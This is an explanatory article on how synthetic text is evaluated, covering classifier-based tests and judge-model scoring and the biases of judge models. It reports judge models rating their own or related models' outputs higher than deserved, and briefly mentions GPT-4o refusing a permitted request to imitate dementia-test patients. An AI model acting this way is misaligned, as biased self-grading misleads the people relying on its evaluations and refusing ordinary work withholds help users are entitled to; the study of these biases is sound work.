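# Evaluating synthetic text with judge-model scores and with classifiers trained on real text

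## Synthetic text, and what it means for it to be useful

Synthetic text is text that a language model generates to stand in for a real corpus or add to one. Researchers and companies use it mostly to train other models and sometimes to test them. The makers of every synthetic corpus would have preferred to use real text. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual obstacles: real text is too scarce, costs too much to collect, or would expose the people in it if used directly.

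Privacy is the obstacle to using real text in medicine and law, where the useful documents are clinical notes and court files. A model trained on real records can reproduce parts of them, so Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a common and dangerous misconception. The standard remedy is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output would be roughly the same whether or not any one person's record was included. For narrow tasks, the bigger obstacle is a scarcity of real text. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), for instance, supplies generated course reviews for measuring how well a system identifies a student's opinion of each part of a course.

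Film reviews are the example from here on. The real corpus is a well-known collection of reviews from the film site IMDb, each labelled positive or negative, and the task is to train a classifier (a program that assigns each text to a class) to tell the two apart. Suppose the real reviews can't be used. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, generated replacements with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3,000 for each sentiment. They told the model to imagine being a reviewer on IMDb, asked for a review with a given sentiment and word limit, and repeatedly asked for something more diverse than the previous reviews. Each review's intended label is the sentiment the prompt asked for, even if the text doesn't express it, because nobody read the reviews to label them.

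Li and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt into a classifier, separately on equal amounts of real and synthetic text. It classified 87.6% of real test reviews correctly after training on real reviews and 81.5% after training on synthetic ones, so the synthetic reviews were useful for training, but less useful than the real ones.

### Quality, fidelity, diversity and utility

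People call synthetic text "good" for several different reasons, and the field's terms don't keep them separate. Long, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation*, ask for "faithfulness", which covers both correct grammar and correct labels. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, use "fidelity" both for keeping to the intended content and for matching the target distribution. Narrower definitions make it easier to see that a set of synthetic reviews can be good by one definition and bad by the others.

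**Quality** here means quality of writing, and a single text can have it. A synthetic set might contain "A luminous and assured drama, anchored by a superb central performance", "An assured and luminous thriller, anchored by a superb ensemble", and a few negative reviews that replace the praise with "muddled" and "lifeless". An editor would change nothing. But hardly anyone on IMDb writes like a film poster, and the reviews all share one template. A classifier that has learned a dozen adjectives from them can't use those adjectives to classify a real review that says "well, my wife liked it".

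Synthetic text can look better than real text because it is more typical. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) placed one generated entry among three real ones and asked a strong language model to find the lower-quality entry. Random guessing would miss the generated entry 75% of the time. On some datasets the miss rate was well above that, so the model was choosing real entries as the poor ones more often than chance. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that a generator keeps to the most common patterns, while real data contains many oddities, which look worse.

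**Fidelity** is how closely the distribution of the synthetic text matches that of the real text. If a tenth of real reviews are rambling plot summaries with an opinion in the last line, then about a tenth of the synthetic ones should be too. Picture a large set full of things like "saw this on tape in 94, brother hated it, ending is dumb but ok" and "Not as good as the book. 6/10 maybe 7", in the same proportions as on the site, with labels that someone assigned by tossing a coin. The texts have fidelity. The writing is poor, and no classifier can learn sentiment from coin tosses. (Diversity is the one property this set can't lack, since a set that matches the real distribution has to cover its variety.)

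Fidelity is also hard to judge from a single sentence. In the course-review benchmark, a language model distinguished whole synthetic reviews from real ones with 93% accuracy, but when it saw one sentence at a time, its accuracy fell to 60%, not far above chance. Each sentence carried a weak signal, and the signals added up over a full review.

The usual measure of fidelity for text is a score called MAUVE. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measure two kinds of error: generating text that people wouldn't write, and failing to generate text that they do write. They take a sample of real texts and a sample of generated ones, and turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. They sort the embeddings into clusters and count what share of each sample lands in each cluster, which gives two histograms,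 P for the real text and Q for the generated text. Clusters with many generated texts but few real ones are a sign of the first error, and clusters with real texts but no generated ones are a sign of the second. Pillutla and colleagues then measure how far P and Q each lie from a blend of the two, λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ moves from 0 to 1, the two distances, rescaled so that closer means larger, trace a curve, and the area under the curve is the score. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100, and a higher score means that P and Q are closer. The score depends heavily on settings such as the number of clusters, so comparing scores from different studies reveals little. It also doesn't depend on labels, so the coin-toss set would score very well.

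**Diversity** is how much of the variety in real text the synthetic text covers. A diverse set can still be badly written, unlike anything on the site and useless for training. For example, "basement stairs the the scare horror", "penguins documentary my cried wife", "book longer book better" and "explosion loud cannot dialogue", again with random labels, cover horror, documentaries, adaptations and complaints about the sound. The opposite problem, mode collapse, is more common. It occurs when a generator produces only a few of the kinds of text found in the real corpus.

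The type of model that generates the text matters a lot. A base model has only been pretrained on large amounts of text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B mostly produced higher-quality but less diverse text than the base version. Over 500 generated newsgroup messages, the instruction-tuned version covered 14 of the 20 groups, compared with 19 for the base version.

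**Utility** is how well the text serves a stated use, which for the film reviews is training a classifier to work on real reviews. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) includes samples of film reviews generated as training data, such as "The movie was terrible" and "The action level plot of the movie was not up to mark". Each one states its label plainly, so a classifier could plausibly learn a fair amount from a few hundred like them, even though they are neither good criticism nor representative of IMDb reviews.

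*EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that synthetic text can be useful with almost no fidelity. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each generated 2,000 film reviews from the same two example reviews. The instruction-tuned model's reviews got a MAUVE score of 0.8, near the bottom of the scale, while a sample of real reviews scored 89.3. Yet BERT classified 84.4% of real reviews correctly after training on the instruction-tuned model's reviews, compared with 90.7% after training on real text. The base model's reviews scored much higher on MAUVE, at 28.6, but training on them raised accuracy only to 86.3%.

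That result holds for one use, and the same texts might rank differently for another, so any claim that synthetic text is useful needs to name the use. *SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, illustrates this with two tasks. A sentiment or topic classifier mostly needs the right features at about the right frequencies, so documents that contradict themselves halfway through may do it no harm. Coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person or thing, needs documents that are coherent from start to finish.

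### Four ways to pair training and test data

A classifier can be trained on either real or synthetic reviews and tested on either, which gives four combinations.

| Train on | Test on | Question it answers for the film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real (TRTR) | How well can this classifier do when no synthetic text is involved? This is the real baseline. |
| Synthetic | Real (TSTR) | Does a classifier that has seen only synthetic reviews work on real ones? |
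| Real | Synthetic (TRTS) | Does a classifier that has learned from real reviews recover the intended labels of synthetic ones? |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | Would someone who had only synthetic reviews rank competing classifiers in the right order? |

The synthetic/synthetic pairing differs from the others because its accuracy means little until it is compared with the real/real results for the same classifiers. In *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018) consider a data-holder who wants outside researchers to find the best method without seeing the data. These researchers compare methods on a synthetic copy, which is useful if the method that does better on the copy also does better on the original. Jordon and colleagues score a generator by the share of pairs of methods that rank in the same order on both datasets. Their experiment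 on medical records used 12 methods, which makes 66 pairs.

They also showed that this kind of utility can differ from usefulness for training. They made a mock synthetic dataset by flipping each patient's label with some probability. More flipping makes the data worse for training, so the TSTR score falls. Agreement between the rankings did not fall steadily, and it held up as the flipping rate rose from 10% to 15%. Noise that makes every method perform worse may not change how the methods rank.

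For training, the direct test is TSTR. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, proposed it for generated hospital data, and the procedure carries over to text with little change:

1. Split the real labelled data into a training part and a test part.
2. Build the generator using the training part only.
3. Generate synthetic examples, each with an intended label.
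4. Train a classifier on the synthetic examples.
5. Measure its accuracy on the real test part.

Jordon and colleagues write the score as an average over k learning methods,

TSTR = (1/k) · Σᵢ m(Aᵢ(S), R),

where S is the synthetic training set, R the real test set, Aᵢ(S) the classifier that method i produces from S, and m the performance measure, such as accuracy. Many papers on text use a single classifier, so k is 1. What makes the test direct is that it carries out the intended use in miniature and checks whether it worked. The score still needs the real baseline next to it. The 81.5% that Li and colleagues got from synthetic reviews is hard to interpret alone, but beside their 87.6% from real reviews it shows a loss of about six points.

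People still use other tests because TSTR needs real test data with labels, and a shortage of labelled real data is often why they turned to synthetic text. The synthetic text may need labels too, if the generator wasn't given intended ones. Ramesh and colleagues consider hand labelling too slow and expensive for comparing generation methods, so they have an existing model label the synthetic text and keep the human labels for the real test set.

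TSTR also needs a new training run for every candidate dataset. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared six private generation methods on four corpora, at two privacy levels and with three random seeds, which takes well over a hundred runs even excluding the methods that failed. BERT is small enough to make this manageable. But someone adjusting a prompt twenty times in an afternoon will not want to train a classifier after each change, and with a large model, doing so would be too expensive.

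A TSTR score depends on the task, so a hospital that releases synthetic notes for general research has no single score to compute, because it can't know what its users will train. Even with a known task, the result depends on the classifier, as *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* (2022) points out for both TSTR and TRTS. *ContinuousBench* (2026) used Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to classify IMDb film reviews. It got 94.2% right with no training, 95.9% after training on differentially private synthetic reviews, 96.4% after training on non-private synthetic ones and 97.0% after training on real ones. The range is only 2.8 points, so on this task, with this model, nearly any synthetic dataset would look like a good substitute for real data. TSTR on film reviews separates good datasets from bad ones mainly when the classifier is a weaker one,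 such as BERT, that has more to learn from training.

So people often use two measures that take less work as stand-ins for TSTR. One is a quality score, which a judge model (a language model prompted to rate texts) gives each text for how well it is written. The other is TRTS, the accuracy of a classifier trained on real text when it labels synthetic text. Neither requires training on the candidate data, since the judge model is ready-made and a single classifier can check any number of synthetic datasets. People use these measures because well-written reviews with recognisable sentiment ought to make decent training data. However, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found synthetic film reviews that beat real ones on both measures, and still concluded that the synthetic reviews were "a poor proxy for real text". How much can we infer about utility from a high score on each measure?

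## How a judge model scores a text

A judge model scores a text much as a hired rater would. It takes the text, a description of good writing and a scale, and outputs a number. For about twenty years before judge models, researchers who wanted an automatic score mostly counted the words and phrases that a generated text shared with a reference, which is a text a person had written for the same task. This method doesn't suit film reviews, because two good reviews of the same film can have no phrases in common.

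Two papers set out how to score text with a judge model. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had GPT-4 fill in a rating form for news summaries and chat replies. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare the answers of six chatbots. Both papers dealt with text that people read for its own sake, where a generated summary that scores higher than a human one is a good result. Synthetic text that stands in for real text should resemble it, so scoring higher than the real text is another difference between the two.

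For film reviews, the procedure is:

1. Choose the criteria, such as fluency or coherence, and define each in a sentence.
2. Write a prompt with the task, the criteria, the scale and a slot for one review.
3. Fix the format of the answer so that a program can extract the number.
4. Run the prompt on every review, and either take the number in the answer or compute one from the probabilities of the possible answers.
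5. Average the scores.
6. Put a sample of real reviews through the same prompt and the same judge model, and compare the two averages.

Liu and colleagues also had the judge model write its own instructions. They gave it the definition of coherence, for example, and it produced a short list of steps: find the article's main points, check that the summary covers them in a clear order, then assign a score. They added that list to the prompt for every summary.

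### A rubric for synthetic text

Banayeeanzade and colleagues wrote a rubric of this kind for their private synthetic text. They tell the judge model to act as a precise evaluator of writing and give four ratings.

| Rating | Scale | What earns a high mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1 to 5 | Sentences that run smoothly and sound natural |
| Grammar | 1 to 5 | Correct sentence structure, tenses, agreement and punctuation |
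| Coherence | 1 to 5 | A sensible order, with each idea leading to the next |
| Overall | 1 to 10 | Good writing taken as a whole, with factual accuracy left out |

The judge model must reply with only a JSON object (a format that programs can read) whose values are all whole numbers. It gives the overall rating as a separate judgement rather than a sum of the other three ratings, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues report this overall rating as the quality score.

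Leaving out factual accuracy is reasonable here, because a synthetic review can describe a film that doesn't exist without harming a sentiment classifier. Some of the other omissions matter more.

The rubric has no questions about whether a text matches its intended label, is typical of the corpus, or repeats other texts. If the generator was told to write a negative review and wrote a positive one, the judge model can't detect the error, because its prompt doesn't include the intended label. The review that began "saw this on tape in 94" would lose marks for grammar and fluency, although IMDb has many such reviews. The hundredth review built on one template can score as well as the first.

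The rubric doesn't require the text to be a review. This can matter because models sometimes refuse to write the text they were asked for. In *Towards Synthesizing Normative Data for Cognitive Assessments*, Yan, Chotkowski and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to imitate patients describing a picture in a dementia test. When the prompt was short, it sometimes replied "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." That sentence is fluent, grammatical and coherent, so a judge model that followed the rubric exactly could give it good marks.

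### From an answer to a score

The simplest way to get a score is to take the number that the judge model prints. Liu and colleagues found two problems with this. The model often gives most texts the same score, such as 3 on a five-point scale. It also usually prints whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts tie.

Their solution uses the fact that a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or number before it prints one. They multiply each possible score s by its probability p(s) and add up the results:

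score = Σₛ s · p(s)

Suppose a judge model rates the fluency of two reviews, one of a thriller and one of a comedy, with these probabilities:

| Review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.35 |
| Comedy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 2.80 |

For the thriller, the sum is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.35. Both reviews would get a 3 if the model printed its most likely answer, but the weighted score is above 3 for the thriller and below 3 for the comedy.

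GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it the same question 20 times with random sampling and used the share of answers giving each score in place of that score's probability. This adds some noise. For the thriller review, an average of 20 answers would typically differ from 3.35 by about 0.15, which is usually small enough to keep the two reviews in the right order.

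The weighting helped the weaker judge model more. Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of news summaries, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-3.5, weighting raised the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. For GPT-4, it raised the correlation only from 0.502 to 0.514, and the self-written instructions made a similarly small difference.

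Weighting also matters less when the aim is to score a whole dataset. If the judge model samples its answers at random, the average over 2,000 reviews is close to the average of the weighted scores. This doesn't hold if the model always gives its most likely answer, because 2,000 reviews like the thriller's would then tie with 2,000 like the comedy's.

### What the average leaves out

An average quality score, like a TSTR score, needs a baseline from real text, because real text can't be expected to get full marks. Real IMDb reviews averaged 6.7 on the rubric above. Even careful human writing falls short of the maximum when people rate it. In *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025), experts rated Russian-language answers to a wide range of writing and reasoning tasks, mostly on a scale from 0 to 2, and the human-written answers averaged 1.55.

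The real baseline also has to come from the same judge model and the same prompt wording. Zheng and colleagues point out that absolute scores are likely to shift when the model changes. The instructions that Banayeeanzade and colleagues print introduce the text as "synthetic", and changing that word for the real reviews would change the test.

A real baseline doesn't fix the problem of repetition, though, because the judge model scores one review at a time. A dataset's quality score is the average of these scores and depends on nothing else. Replacing a synthetic set with 2,000 copies of its best review, which scored 9, would raise the average to 9 but make the set nearly worthless for training.

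Real cases are less extreme, but they work the same way. Yan and colleagues had the smaller model GPT-4o-mini imitate two healthy women, aged 72 and 73. One description began "Um, there's a woman, she's in the kitchen" and the other "Um, there's a woman in the kitchen." Either is believable alone, but the two are too alike, and a judge model can't detect that with only one of them in its prompt.

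Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured this kind of repetition in film reviews by counting distinct three-word openings. Reviews from the instruction-tuned model had far fewer distinct openings than real reviews, and the share of new openings fell quickly as the model generated more reviews. The judge model rated these same reviews above real ones.

A judge model that read several reviews at once would catch gross repetition, but it would need large batches to catch anything subtler. Suppose one template accounts for 2% of a synthetic set, or 40 near-copies among 2,000 reviews. A random batch of 20 has only about a 6% chance of containing at least two of them. Counting how often each opening appears, or comparing embeddings across the whole set, is a more direct way to look for repetition. The same reasoning applies to other properties of a set, such as its share of rambling plot summaries.

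### Other questions for a judge model

Zheng and colleagues describe three formats for judging with a model. In single-answer grading, also called pointwise judging, the model scores one text, as with the rubric above. In pairwise comparison, it reads two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, it also gets a reference to compare the text with.

Pairwise comparison can detect differences too small to change a score out of 10, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. A set of 2,000 reviews makes almost two million pairs, so in practice people compare a sample. The order of the two texts can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same text wins twice.

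A reference answer helps most when the question has a correct answer. When GPT-4 graded answers to maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the problem separately, then put its solution in the grading prompt.

For synthetic text, a judge model can also check the label. The model classifies a review as positive or negative, and a program compares the answer with the intended label. This resembles TRTS, but uses a prompted model instead of a classifier trained on real reviews. A judge model can also assess whether the text looks real. Yan and colleagues asked how closely each simulated patient's description resembled natural human speech, on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 meant that nobody could tell the difference.

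Asking a judge model which of two texts is more like the real documents comes closest to measuring fidelity. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *DP-RFT* to compare two ways of imitating private documents. Their own method, also called DP-RFT, trains a generator by rewarding it for texts that resemble the private ones. The older method, Aug-PE, repeatedly prompts a fixed model and keeps the results that come closest. For each comparison, they gave GPT-4o a randomly chosen private document and one text from each method, with the two texts in random order. They told it to compare word choice, style and tone, ignore the subject matter, and explain its reasoning before choosing a text or declaring a tie. They ran 100 comparisons for each of four datasets (medical abstracts, BBC news articles, chat logs and meeting transcripts), and GPT-4o preferred DP-RFT on all four.

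One of the meeting transcripts shows how much the question given to the judge matters. The Aug-PE text was formal and well organised, with headings and bullet points, while the DP-RFT text was a casual conversation. GPT-4o chose the DP-RFT text because the real transcript was also a casual conversation. A judge model with a writing-quality rubric might well have preferred the Aug-PE text.

Aug-PE, which works partly by having a model fill in blanks, produced a garbled news article that included remarks about its own missing phrases. In a comparison with another article, GPT-4o's response mentioned the odd phrases but described them as "a more interpretative approach". It still chose the other article. The question was about style, so GPT-4o treated the broken text as a style. A question about coherence would have suited this text better.

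Comparing generated text with a real document doesn't solve the problem of repetition either, and can even reward repetition. Suppose 70% of real reviews are chatty and 30% are formal. One generator matches that mix, another writes only chatty reviews, and the judge model always picks the text whose style matches the real review in the prompt. In 70% of comparisons, both generated reviews are chatty, so they tie. In the other 30%, the first generator's review is formal, and it wins only if the real review is also formal. The chatty-only generator therefore wins 21% of all comparisons, and the first generator wins 9%.

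Something like this may have happened with the chat logs. GPT-4o judged DP-RFT's logs better, but Aug-PE's were closer to the distribution of real logs, at a distance of 0.39 against 0.74 with no privacy noise. Xu and colleagues think that Aug-PE's logs may be more varied. They were not more useful, though, since a small language model trained on DP-RFT's logs was slightly better at predicting real ones.

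A score's name doesn't always show what the judge model was asked to rate. While training their generator, Xu and colleagues used a second GPT-4o rating, from 1 to 10, which they describe as measuring how well each text followed its prompt. But the wording they print is broader, listing helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. A text could lose marks for being shallow even if it did exactly what the prompt asked.

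### Cost and agreement with people

The writing-quality rubric needs no reference text and no labels. (Comparing a text with real documents does require reference text, and if those documents are private, whoever runs the judge model needs permission to process them.) Using a judge model is also cheap. The experts who worked for Martynov and colleagues took about three minutes per rating, and the whole project took 24,447 hours and cost $262,316. At that speed, experts would need more than 400 hours to give four ratings to each of 2,000 film reviews, while a judge model needs 2,000 short calls.

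Judge models are good at finding text that is plainly broken. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a small one, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, to discard generated reviews with a quality score below 6. They had generated the reviews from a base model at high randomness, which produces variety but also some nonsense. The filtered set had slightly better fidelity (a MAUVE score of 72.3 versus 69.4), and training on it gave slightly higher accuracy on real reviews (84.3% versus 83.9%). Both gains are smaller than the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that the filter did no harm.

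The main argument for trusting judge models is that they often agree with people. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six chatbots to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, while they agreed with one another 81% of the time. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. So a judge model can be reliable at telling good text from bad but much less reliable at choosing between two decent texts.

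More recent results are less favorable to judge models. Martynov and colleagues had experts rate answers from seven language models, one criterion at a time, with at least two experts for each rating. They gave judge models the same answers, criteria and scoring rules. The Spearman correlation with the experts averaged 0.674 for GPT-4o and 0.647 for DeepSeek-R1, and Martynov and colleagues conclude that even top models can't yet fully replace expert raters. Both judge models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do better. But M-Prometheus-14B, a model built specifically for judging, had a correlation of only 0.019, which is no better than guessing. Agreement therefore has to be checked for the particular judge model and kind of text.

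To test agreement on synthetic text, Yan and colleagues had two people and a judge model rate 30 of the simulated patient descriptions for how natural they seemed. The two people's ratings correlated at 0.66 with each other, while the judge model's correlated at 0.448 and 0.392 with theirs. Yan and colleagues call this comparable to agreement between humans, which is generous. The sample is also very small, so the correlation of 0.448 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

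Even a judge model that agreed perfectly with people would not detect repetition across reviews, because people who rate one review at a time can't see it either. A judge model can also rank texts much as people do and still score them all too high. Yan and colleagues' judge model gave an average of 3.4 out of 4, while the two people gave 2.4 and 2.8. If a judge model overrates real text by the same amount, comparison with a real baseline cancels the error. If it overrates text written by language models more, the comparison favours the synthetic text.

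## What judge models favour besides quality

Suppose a judge model scores two film reviews with the writing-quality rubric. It gives a 9 to "A luminous and assured drama, anchored by a superb central performance" and a 4 to one that begins "saw this on tape in 94". Both scores are correct, because the rubric covers only the quality of the writing. The scores measure polish, so they don't show which review is the better stand-in for IMDb text. A more accurate judge model wouldn't help, because it would score the polished review higher even more reliably.

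A judge model is biased when its score changes with something its prompt didn't ask about, such as the length of a review, its position in the prompt or the model that wrote it. Changing the question fixes a prompt that asks about the wrong thing, but a bias can remain after the change.

To measure a bias, researchers have to hold quality fixed while varying something else, or measure quality separately and subtract its effect. Both are hard with film reviews, which have no correct answers to check against. Most of the experiments therefore use news summaries, chatbot answers, maths problems or code, and applying their results to synthetic reviews requires some extrapolation.

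### Familiar text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the perplexity of a text of N words is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions of the next word were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely words. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it was generated by picking likely words. Real reviews, with their typos and personal asides, tend to have higher perplexity.

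Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, tested whether judge models favour low-perplexity text more than people do. They had GPT-4 rate 1,600 machine-written news summaries that experts had already rated, then averaged the perplexity of the summaries at each rating.

| Criterion | GPT-4, rating of 2 | GPT-4, rating of 5 | Experts, rating of 2 | Experts, rating of 5 |
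|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| Factual consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |

The perplexity gap between summaries rated low and high for fluency is almost the same for GPT-4 (1.44) as for the experts (1.32). Low perplexity seems to be a fair part of what people mean by fluency, so it is a reasonable influence on that rating. For coherence, the gap is 2.81 for GPT-4 and only 0.44 for the experts, which looks like a bias. GPT-4 also gave higher coherence ratings to summaries of low-perplexity articles (article perplexity was 6.51 at a rating of 5 and 8.32 at a rating of 2), even though it was rating only the summaries. The experts' ratings showed no such link.

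Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations in which a person had chosen between two chatbots' replies. They grouped the pairs by difference in perplexity and compared how often people and judge models chose each reply. Most of the judge models favoured the low-perplexity reply more strongly than people did, and for most of them it made little difference whether they had written that reply. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judge models prefer their own writing because it is familiar to them.

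Those judge models are now obsolete, and newer work finds that perplexity matters less. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judge models, including GPT-5, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Self-preference was more strongly associated with the length of the text and with a judge model's ability to recognise its own output than with perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in perplexity and the verdict, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation.

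As a remedy, Wataoka and colleagues suggest using a panel of judge models and giving each model less weight on texts that are unusually predictable to it. This requires word probabilities, which they couldn't get for GPT-4. The weighting also can't help when a text is predictable to every model on the panel, as a synthetic review made of stock phrases probably is.

### The judge's own writing, and its relatives'

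Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave each judge model pairs of news summaries, one written by the judge itself and the other by another model or a person. They asked the judge which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, the models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries increased along with it.

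A judge model may favour a text because it recognises the text as its own, but the evidence is mixed. In tests on two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference on one dataset when the summaries carried false author labels, but the labels had no clear effect on the other.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, have the most current measurement. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues computed

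rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, that model's bias is +2. Both placements are of the same answer, so how well the model writes doesn't count for or against it. The bias averaged +1.22 places out of a possible seven and was positive for all eight models, ranging from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

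The formula slightly overstates the effect. When every judge lifts its own answer by b places, it pushes the other seven answers down by b/7 on average. This worsens the outside rank that the formula starts from, so the measured value is 8b/7, and a measured 1.22 means a true lift of about 1.07 places. The formula also uses the other seven judges' rankings in place of the true ranking, because doctors hadn't finished checking the answers.

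Ansari and colleagues tried two obvious precautions. Removing the rubric and asking only for overall quality left the bias at +1.26. Hiding the authors' names also made little difference, with a bias of +1.24 when names were hidden and +1.15 when they were shown. Evidently, something in the text itself is enough to make current judge models favour their own answers, even without a label.

Features that a judge model favours can pass from one model to another through synthetic text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The same two models then judged the trained copies, which the study calls students, against each other. The study's leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of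 both judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student a 60% win rate and the other gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

| Relation between generator and judge model | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge model's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
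| Same family, distant versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

The effect doesn't always appear. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two generators and judges, the leakage score was −0.1%. Where leakage did occur, it didn't depend on the judges recognising their students' answers, which they identified only about as often as chance. Yet a BERT classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had learned recognisable patterns.

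Li, Sun and colleagues looked for those habits by having another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, neutralising the style cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format cut it to 9.8%. In a separate test against human verdicts, however, paraphrasing didn't reduce GPT-4's bias towards its students (17.8 points before, 18.7 after). Rewriting synthetic text has the further drawback that the judge model then scores a different text from the one somebody plans to use.

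The usual remedy is to use a judge model from another family. The table suggests that this removes much of the problem, but it depends on knowing which models are related. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and one company's model may have learned from another's output. Models can also be similar without any known link. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of family preference in panels, cites evidence that judge models favour models that behave like them.

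### How much self-preference is deserved

A judge model that ranks its own answers first may be right. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors and still overrated it slightly. How often a judge model prefers its own answers is therefore weak evidence of bias without a measure of how good those answers are.

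In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether judge models' preference for their own answers was justified, using maths, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On the maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. When the strongest judge models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually better.

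But when Qwen2.5-72B got a maths problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge model compares its own answers with another model's on 100 problems, only one answer to each problem is right, and the judge's own answer is right in 95. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5, then 96% of its votes for itself are correct, even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the problems it got wrong.

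Even the 86% may not be entirely due to favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem will have trouble spotting mistakes in any answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which compares how often a judge model votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Self-preference is then measured as how much more often the judge votes for its own.

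Pombal and colleagues made a similar comparison using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas". Among answers that failed these requirements, they divided the rate at which each judge model wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judge models had ratios above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

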